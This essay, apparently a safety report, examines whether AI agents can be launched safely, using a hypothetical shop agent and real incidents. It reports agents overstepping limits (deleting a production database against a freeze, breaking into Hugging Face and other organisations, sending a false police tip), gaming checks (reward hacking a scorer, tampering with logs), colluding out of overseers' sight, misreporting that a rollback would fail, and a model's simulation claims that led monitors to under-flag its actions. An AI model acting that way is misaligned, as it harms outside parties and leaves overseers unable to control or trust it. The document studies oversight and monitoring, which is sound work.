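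Suppose the agent saves the shop $1 per session, or $20,000 a week. Delaying the whole launch by four weeks to gather more evidence about refunds would cost $80,000, though delaying only the refund tool might cost less. The extra evidence isn't worth delaying the whole launch when the daily cap is $9,000 and somebody checks the queue every day. The same calculation doesn't justify launching the email tool early, because the shop would keep the savings while any leaks would harm its customers.

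Supporters of requiring evidence before launch can reply that a limited trial provides data from real use without exposing everyone. Article 9 of the AI Act already lets providers include tests in real-world conditions under Article 60. As adopted in 2024, Article 60 generally required participants' informed consent and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Both conditions address the original complaint that failures harm people who never agreed to the risk.

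The shop could invite 500 customers to try the agent and tell them it is new. Staff would approve every email and refund before it went out, and the engineers would write down beforehand which results would stop the trial. If the customer with the shared inbox took part, a careful staff member might stop the email, because the customer had explained her situation in the same conversation. The engineers could then correct the safety case before anyone else was at risk.

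A trial can still harm people outside it. OpenAI's long-running model posted its work publicly while only employees had access to the model, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test. The limits on what the agent can do therefore have to be in place before the trial starts. The shop will also learn little about rare failures from a small trial, and it won't learn how the agent performs without staff approval if staff approve everything. To learn that, the shop could widen the agent's permissions in stages, updating the safety case before each increase. The email tool should probably be the last to work without approval, because customers would bear most of the harm.

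## Can the worst failures be named before launch?

People who want to build guardrails against the most severe failures first assume that engineers can name those failures before launch. People who prefer to learn from use think engineers are bad at this. The email that showed a customer's new home address to her former partner supports both views. The shop's engineers had foreseen this type of harm, since the exposure of customer records to a stranger was second on their launch list, but they hadn't foreseen that it could happen through an inbox that two people could open.

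So a team might be good at naming harms but poor at naming the paths that lead to them. Three public incidents give some evidence on each. For each incident, we can check whether anyone had already published a description of the harm, or of the path, detailed enough for an engineer to write a test.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, he reported, the agent deleted the app's production database, although he had ordered a freeze on changes and told it to do nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did, so he recovered the data and mainly lost time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad,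 apologised publicly.

The harm was already on OWASP's published list for language-model applications. The list included excessive agency, and one of its examples was an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, published three months earlier, also included excessive agency.

The list also covered how the failure happened, because OWASP's example describes the same weakness. Lemkin's agent had permission to delete production data, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, a practice careful software teams had followed long before agents existed.

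Nine months after the Replit case, a different company's agent deleted the PocketOS database. This kind of failure was well known by then. Separating the environments hadn't prevented it, because the agent found a stray connection to the production data. An engineer who had studied the Replit case would have known that an agent might delete the database, but could still have missed that connection.

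### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack began while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any of the challenges. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

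METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report from the same investigation, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening.

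The attack affected OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents also got into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and obtained credentials that exposed some of its internal data to the public internet. The full damage may be greater, because OpenAI let outside investigators examine only the week of the attack.

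OpenAI had anticipated this type of harm. It kept the agents in sandboxes partly to stop them from reaching other people's systems, and its policy on dangerous capabilities already covered cyberattacks.

The path is harder to judge. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists the causes OpenAI identified: reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Researchers had written about reward hacking for years, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had warned in 2025 of secret collusion and coordinated swarm attacks. An engineer who had read this earlier work would have known about the individual behaviours, but would have needed a good deal of imagination to combine them into a test.

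The result startled even people who study such risks for a living. One of METR's investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and began her account with what had surprised her.

However, OpenAI's staff had already seen part of the path. Engadget reports that they noticed agents using the improvised board in May and cut off access. Agents kept finding other ways out, and the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't know about the board. This supports learning from use, as long as the people who notice a problem tell the people who can act on it.

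Anthropic's models caused the same type of harm in a simpler way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic later found that each incident involved a single instance of Claude that did not try to coordinate with other agents, so a guardrail designed to detect coordination between agents would have missed all three.

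### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed some milder failures from its tests and its own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
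- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. Many began with unclear or impossible tasks, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one case, a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

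The police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Its task was to invent sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. On 18 July, the model wrote in the form that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

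The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

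The police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, so it did almost no direct damage. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police in October. A more convincing tip could have led detectives to question an innocent person who lived on that street. It is unclear whether anyone would have been responsible. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that knowingly making a false report to the police is a crime in Pennsylvania, but the law refers to "a person".

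Anthropic had warned of a similar harm 14 months before the tip. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's behaviour and risks), it said the model might email the media and law enforcement to report wrongdoing. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes the passage, which adds that the model could be wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. In February 2026, another Anthropic report described a model sending emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

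But the system card describes a model that responds to apparent wrongdoing by its users, whereas Haiku was filling in a form for practice. An engineer writing a test from the system card would probably have shown the model evidence of fraud and checked whether it contacted anyone, and Haiku could have passed that test and still sent the tip.

### What the published lists got right

| Incident | Was the type of harm already public? | Was the path already public? |
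|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, in OWASP's example of deletion without confirmation | Yes, in the same example |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, and the Replit case was well known | Partly: excess permissions were, but not the stray connection |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, as a reason for isolating test agents | In parts, but probably not the combination |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Yes, as mistaken reports to law enforcement | Probably not |

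These results suggest that teams can name types of harm more reliably than the paths that lead to them. The evidence is weak, though, because the incidents became famous, three of the four involved companies whose main business is AI, and the judgments in the table were made in hindsight, when earlier warnings are easy to find.

Vague entries are even easier to match to incidents. "Rogue agents", the last item on OWASP's December 2025 list for agents, could describe almost any case in this section. The incident OWASP cites for that item is the Replit deletion, which happened five months before the list came out, so the match between them is not evidence of foresight.

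The larger collections of incidents don't settle whether the worst failures can be named before launch, either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users didn't want. Such failures are clearly not isolated, but the count doesn't show how many of them were on an earlier list. The OECD record of Anthropic's security breaches comes from a public monitor that labels each event as an incident or a hazard and explains why, but that classification doesn't show whether anyone predicted the event.

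OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications comes closest, because it drew on incident data. But excessive agency, one of the categories that data supports, is too broad to lead a team to check police tip forms.

### Rules that name an outcome

If engineers can foresee a harm but not how an agent might cause it, they should write an outcome rule, which forbids the result however the agent reaches it. A path rule forbids only one way of causing the harm, such as logging in to a website.

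Haiku's instructions were mostly path rules. The ban on submitting "anything destructive" was closer to an outcome rule, but it relied on the model's judgment of what was destructive, and the model may not have classified a practice entry in a form that way. An outcome rule works as a guardrail only if software can check it without relying on the agent's judgment. One example is "no unapproved write to an outside system", where a write means adding, changing or deleting anything there.

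This rule would have covered the police tip, the visa applications and the commands on other people's servers. It would even have covered the link shorteners, because they have to store each new link. The people writing the rule would not have needed to think of police forms or short links in advance.

That rule would not have covered all of Anthropic's cases. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how Claude Mythos 5, while trying to identify the location in a photo, sent requests directly to the server behind a government property map. Reading data changes nothing on the server, so preventing this requires a limit on what the agent can read. A rule about outside systems would also have missed the Replit and PocketOS cases, where the deleted databases belonged to the users. A separate rule could forbid deleting production data without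 approval.

A rule also needs something to enforce it. OpenAI never meant its agents to have access to Hugging Face's systems, but the agents got past the controls, and a clearer ban wouldn't have helped.

After its own security breaches, Anthropic adopted a rule about outcomes rather than a list of dangerous websites. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, cyber evaluations should by default run in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's own interface. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like that in the report.

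In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that developers should tell agents what they may do as well as what they may not do. She thinks instructions to an agent are never complete, whereas a human worker told only "don't buy anything or log in" would still know not to invent an eyewitness account. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, argues in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have and which of their actions require approval.

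Suppose the shop lets its agent trace parcels on courier companies' websites, which it does in 4,000 sessions a week. The engineers forbid it to log in, buy anything or redirect a parcel, but they don't forbid it to use the courier's form for reporting lost parcels. One day it uses that form to report a coat as lost when a neighbour has it. If the agent submits something wrong once in 10,000 of these sessions, it will do so about 20 times a year.

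With an outcome rule, the agent could read the courier's pages but submit nothing without staff approval. The rule would also stop it from rating the driver or signing the customer up for a newsletter. But entering a tracking number in a search box is a submission too, so the rule would block the agent's task. The engineers would have to allow that form and check that it can't change anything. An agent that uses hundreds of websites would need so many exceptions that someone would probably be tempted to drop the rule.

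Outcome rules can also fail by only approximating the harm they are meant to prevent. In the case of the leaked address, the engineers wanted to keep the wrong person from learning where somebody lives, but their outcome rule only limited who the email tool could send to. Software can check an email's recipient but not who else reads the inbox, so the later ban on home addresses was the better rule.

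### How to test whether teams can foresee failures

A proper test would compare the incidents that followed launch with risk lists that teams had dated and published beforehand. Each list should have a fixed length, perhaps 20 entries, because otherwise a team could match every incident by listing every possible failure. People who had no part in writing the list should decide whether each incident matches an entry, and should score separately whether the list predicted the harm and whether it predicted how the harm came about. They should give the most weight to severe incidents, since a list that predicts only minor failures, such as rudeness, isn't much use.

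Some of the material for this test already exists. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months. By mid-July 2026, its alignment researchers had also published case studies, with examples such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript or coaching a human to act on its behalf. None of these closely matches any of the four categories Anthropic disclosed in October. The researchers were studying models that pursue their own motives against a user's instructions, and never claimed to predict which failures would come next, so the mismatch shouldn't be scored as a failed forecast. Anyone running the test has to decide beforehand which documents count as predictions.

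Counting only incidents would also make a good list look worse than it is. If the shop foresees a failure and builds a guardrail that prevents it, the incidents that still happen will mostly be ones missing from the list. The test must therefore count blocked attempts too. For example, when the email tool blocked an attempt to send a customer's record to the address in a delivery note, both the harm and the path were already on the launch list.

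Another difficulty is that nobody has a full record of incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, US Congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed it was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. That may be changing. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Trump administration officials said on 9 October that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address such incidents. But a private notice to the victim wouldn't help researchers much unless somebody also published it.

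The shop can run a small version of the test on itself. It dates its launch list, and after a year it checks the list against every severe failure and near miss. Suppose there are 12. If the list included the harm in ten of them but the path to it in only three, the engineers should spend less time imagining attacks and more time on rules about outcomes. If the list included the harm in only four, they can't rely on it to decide what to guard against, and should have staff read many more sessions.

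## Does usage data reveal rare, severe failures in time?

Staff can find a leak of customer records in the usage data only after it has happened. Whether that is soon enough depends on how many leaks are likely to happen before the shop notices one, and how long it takes to notice.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has handled n sessions without a leak. If a leak has probability p in each session, and sessions don't affect each other, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop wants the highest p that is still compatible with its record. Statisticians usually set the limit where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

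(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, when n is above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication.

After four weeks, or 80,000 sessions, without a leak, the upper limit on the shop's leak rate is 3 in 80,000, or 39 leaks a year. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 sessions without a leak, or 15 weeks. A failure that happens on average once in 100,000 sessions has a 95% chance of happening at least once in 15 weeks, and the first one comes after five weeks on average.

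All this assumes that the shop notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before accepting that there were none. If monitoring notices only a share d of failures, the chance that a session contains a failure the shop notices is p × d, and the limit becomes 3/(nd). For a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions, this gives:

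| Share of failures the shop notices | Time for a 95% chance of noticing one | Average number of failures by the time it notices one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 weeks | 1 |
| Half | 30 weeks | 2 |
| One in ten | 150 weeks | 10 |
| One in 400 | 6,000 weeks | 400 |

If the shop's staff only read 50 random sessions a week, they would notice one in 400 failures. The shop therefore depends almost entirely on blocks, complaints and other signals to find its rarest failures. The formula also assumes that the monitoring misses failures at random. If it misses one kind every time, d is zero for that kind, so waiting longer doesn't help.

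The upper limit is not an estimate of the real rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when people base later decisions on them. If the shop multiplied 39 leaks a year by $15,000 each, it would plan for $585,000 in losses that will probably never happen. The paper recommends combining the clean record with whatever else is known, which at the shop could include how often human staff used to send a record to the wrong person.

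### Changes that restart the count

The agent and the kind of customers it serves have to stay the same for all 15 weeks. A new model can fail in ways the old one never did, so no number of clean sessions with the old model can rule out those failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used a browser tool as a calculator and told the user it had done a search.

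If the shop changes its model every ten weeks, no model reaches 300,000 sessions. The best limit it can get for any one model is 3 leaks in 200,000 sessions, or about 16 leaks a year.

For failures that involve a new tool, the session count starts at zero on the day the tool goes live. For a new group of users, only their own sessions count. If business customers make up 5% of traffic, they produce 1,000 sessions a week and would take almost six years to reach 300,000.

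Some evidence still holds after the model changes. The email tool's limit on recipients is ordinary code, so a new model can't get around it with persuasive text, and the engineers can retest it in minutes.

Estimating future risk from past sessions also requires the sessions to be independent, and attacks are not, because people copy them. If somebody posts a working refund trick, 200 people can use it the same evening, and a year without incidents is little help in predicting that.

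### Anthropic's search of its own records

In July 2026, Anthropic learned that it had noticed only a small share of failures, even though it kept full transcripts. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents and stopped running the evaluations. By 24 July, it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July.

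In each evaluation, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic came across a batch that its first search had missed. This batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

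| Model | What it did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 |
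| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | April 2026 or later | 24 July 2026 |

The oldest incident therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. It began when the model accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's and could no longer reach the target. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that, after getting into the outside system, the model also changed account settings to make that system easier to reach.

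Six of those 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, involved break-ins to real systems. Before 23 July none of these were known, so the rule of three would have put the rate below one in 47,000. That estimate would have been worthless because nobody had been looking for break-ins. Waiting for complaints would have been no better, since the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

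The missed batch shows that the share of failures a search catches depends on which records it covers, as well as how well it recognises the failures in them. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agent overlooked some that also had internet access. A search that covers 90% of the records and recognises 80% of the failures in them finds 72% of all failures.

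Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but less so than the 481 million figure makes it seem. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The search also didn't rule out milder cases, such as the false police tip that Anthropic found later.

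These were evaluation and internal records, not customer traffic. The models had instructions to attack something and ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so the rate of one in 23,500 can't be used to estimate the rate for a refund agent. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

The way the failures stayed hidden does carry over. The evidence was already in the transcripts, but Anthropic looked for it only after another company's incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that the legal duty to report an incident begins only when a company knows about it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report.

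If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it couldn't have found the January incident in August. The shop has a similar reason to keep its traces for longer, although keeping customers' personal data creates a privacy risk. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the tool calls for a year and delete most of the conversation text sooner.

### What the records leave out

A trace shows what the agent did, but often not what happened next. When the agent emailed a customer's new address to an inbox her former partner could open, the email tool recorded only that the message was sent. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested a monitor on a finished transcript from its internal research model. The monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it caused. Anthropic suspects that the tool calls and results alone didn't make the harm clear.

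With Mythos 5, the model's own words had the opposite effect. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The shop should therefore grade suspicious sessions twice, once with the agent's explanations and once without.

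People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on those statements. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

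Customers' silence also limits what usage data can show. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents report that they haven't had one, burglary is probably rare, but if only 10% report this and the rest stay silent, it may not be. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers answer its feedback survey. Four weeks of traffic then produces 1,600 answers, and if none mentions a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is 3 in 1,600, not 3 in 80,000. Even this limit holds only if the people who answer are typical and would know about a leak.

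Complaints are also a poor basis for estimating how common a failure is. Drug regulators have long experience with voluntary reports, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they advise in their guidance against using them to set the stated frequency of a side effect.

Reviewers can also miss a failure because nobody told them to look for it. Before analysing these incidents, Anthropic hadn't closely tracked biased reasoning, its term for a model interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. This is a good reason for the shop's staff to keep writing free-text notes, even after automatic graders do most of the reading.

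### Estimating failures nobody has seen

A team can try to estimate rare failures from a small test instead of waiting for usage data to reveal them. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), behaviour nobody observed in development is likely to become prominent once enough people use a model.

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a message that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every message in a test set, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend to a much larger number of messages.

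Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages. One message in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a leak on each attempt, and the worst message in the set has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The method assumes that −ln(p), where p is the worst message's chance of triggering a leak, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Here it falls from 9.2 at 100 messages to 6.9 at 1,000, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 5.2 and then 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 messages should trigger a leak about 2% of the time, roughly 20 times the rate of the worst message tested.

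In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models in their main misuse test, 72% of forecasts were that close. This is impressive for events outside the test set, but a factor of ten could be the difference between one leak a year and ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

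Measuring a one-in-10,000 chance by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of attempts per message. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which leaves out all other wordings of the same content.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers far more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of one. This let them estimate chances of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

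They also showed that trying each request only once can miss most failures. With one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6%. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. An ordinary paraphrase of one request raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%. A shop that tests one phrasing of each attack may therefore learn very little about other phrasings.

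Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their paraphrased requests to reliably predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%. This supports the general approach of Jones and colleagues, but they split the requests at random, so the result doesn't show what happens when users start asking for different things. The technique also requires access to the model's weights, which a shop that rents its model from a provider doesn't have.

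Other researchers leave the model unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling budget to half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of three steps has a one in 100 chance of following from the one before, the whole event has a one in a million chance. A few thousand samples are enough to measure each step.

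OpenAI ran the most realistic test, since it could compare its forecasts with live traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at what happened after release.

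Across several releases, the simulation's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which happened 35.2 times in 100,000 answers, about 21 times the forecast rate of 1.7.

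Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. With a perfectly realistic simulation, using older conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. Ordinary changes in what people ask may therefore matter less than the shop might fear, although this result comes from ChatGPT's existing users and may not hold for a new customer group.

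OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of the shop's sessions contains five replies, a leak that happens once in 100,000 sessions happens once in 500,000 messages, which is too rare for the method to measure.

Simulation is also harder when an agent can change data. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a company tests its customer-service agents in batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take less than ten minutes. This caught failed tool calls before they reached customers. But the tools that change data return made-up results, so the tests don't show what a real refund or cancellation would do. OpenAI made its simulations more realistic by giving a language model the original session and a database of past tool results to imitate. Another model then did little better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

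None of these forecasts would have given Anthropic advance warning. They extend trends in test results, and Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

### Do minor failures warn of severe ones?

If they do, the shop can study its many minor failures instead of waiting for a leak. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man who wrote in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People draw this as a triangle, and many safety managers concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would also reduce the deaths at the top.

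Safety researchers have argued for decades about whether minor accidents predict fatal ones. Critics of the idea say that the two often have different causes, so a company can prevent many cut fingers without making an explosion less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A review panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistakenly treated its improving rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 mining sites in the United States and found that sites with more of the less severe incidents were also more likely to have a death.

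Both can be true. A badly run mine probably has more accidents of every kind, so minor accidents are useful for comparing mines. But preventing cut fingers at one mine doesn't necessarily prevent an explosion there.

Anthropic's figures on biased reasoning are a small test of the same idea for AI. Anthropic measured how often each model argued its way around a rule late in training, mostly in mild ways. It also measured how often the same model did something severely harmful in a simulation of the hacking exercise.

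| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning | Simulated exercises with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild failures and by far the highest rate of severe ones, so a team that judged the four models by their mild failures would have picked the worst one as the safest. Four models are too few to prove much, their training tasks differed, and the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The mild cases did show what kinds of failure to expect, since Anthropic had described both biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards, but they did not show how severe those failures would become.

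The shop should therefore ignore the total number of minor failures and look for those that share a cause with a severe one. The agent asked again for an order number about 5,600 times in a month, but those failures provide almost no information about leaks. Suppose, though, that it once tells a customer the wrong coat size because it opened somebody else's order. The customer is only confused, but the same mistake could reveal a stranger's address, so that session belongs with the near misses at the top of the list.

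## Do guardrails built from past failures stop new ones, and at what cost?

After each severe failure or near miss, the shop adds a guardrail against it and its variants. The next failure will differ from the last, so a guardrail that stops only exact repeats is of little use. The best-documented test of this approach is auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic built it using a log of its own agents' failures and later made it the default for its customers.

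### From an incident log to a list of rules

Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and gradually stopped paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users who got tired of the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or turn off the checks altogether. Auto mode instead uses a second language model, called a classifier, to decide whether risky actions can run.

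The incident log included three overeager actions of the kind the classifier had to stop. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

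- It is overeager, for example when it uses a credential it happened to find.
- It makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- An attacker redirects it through prompt injection.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this in practice.

It tuned the classifier to the first two causes because it had real examples of them. But the rules describe actions, so they apply whatever the cause. The first release had more than twenty block rules in four groups.

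| Group | Example of a blocked action |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Deleting cloud storage in bulk |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging |
| Crossing a trust boundary | Searching credential stores for something usable |
| Bypassing review or affecting other people | Deploying straight to production |

These rules cover more than the incidents that prompted them. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials. The resulting rule forbids such searches in general, and it would probably have covered the PocketOS agent, which ran in a different company's product. Overeager failures seem to recur across products. In a test scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents destroyed the same old configuration file while doing a harmless task.

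The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project. Most other actions go to a fast first stage that outputs only yes or no and tends to block too much rather than too little. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, because these could contain arguments for approval written by the agent or planted in a malicious web page. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to decide.

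Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview on 24 March, and general availability followed on 10 July. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would do the same a week later. By late November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

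### What the classifier caught and missed

Before the March release, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

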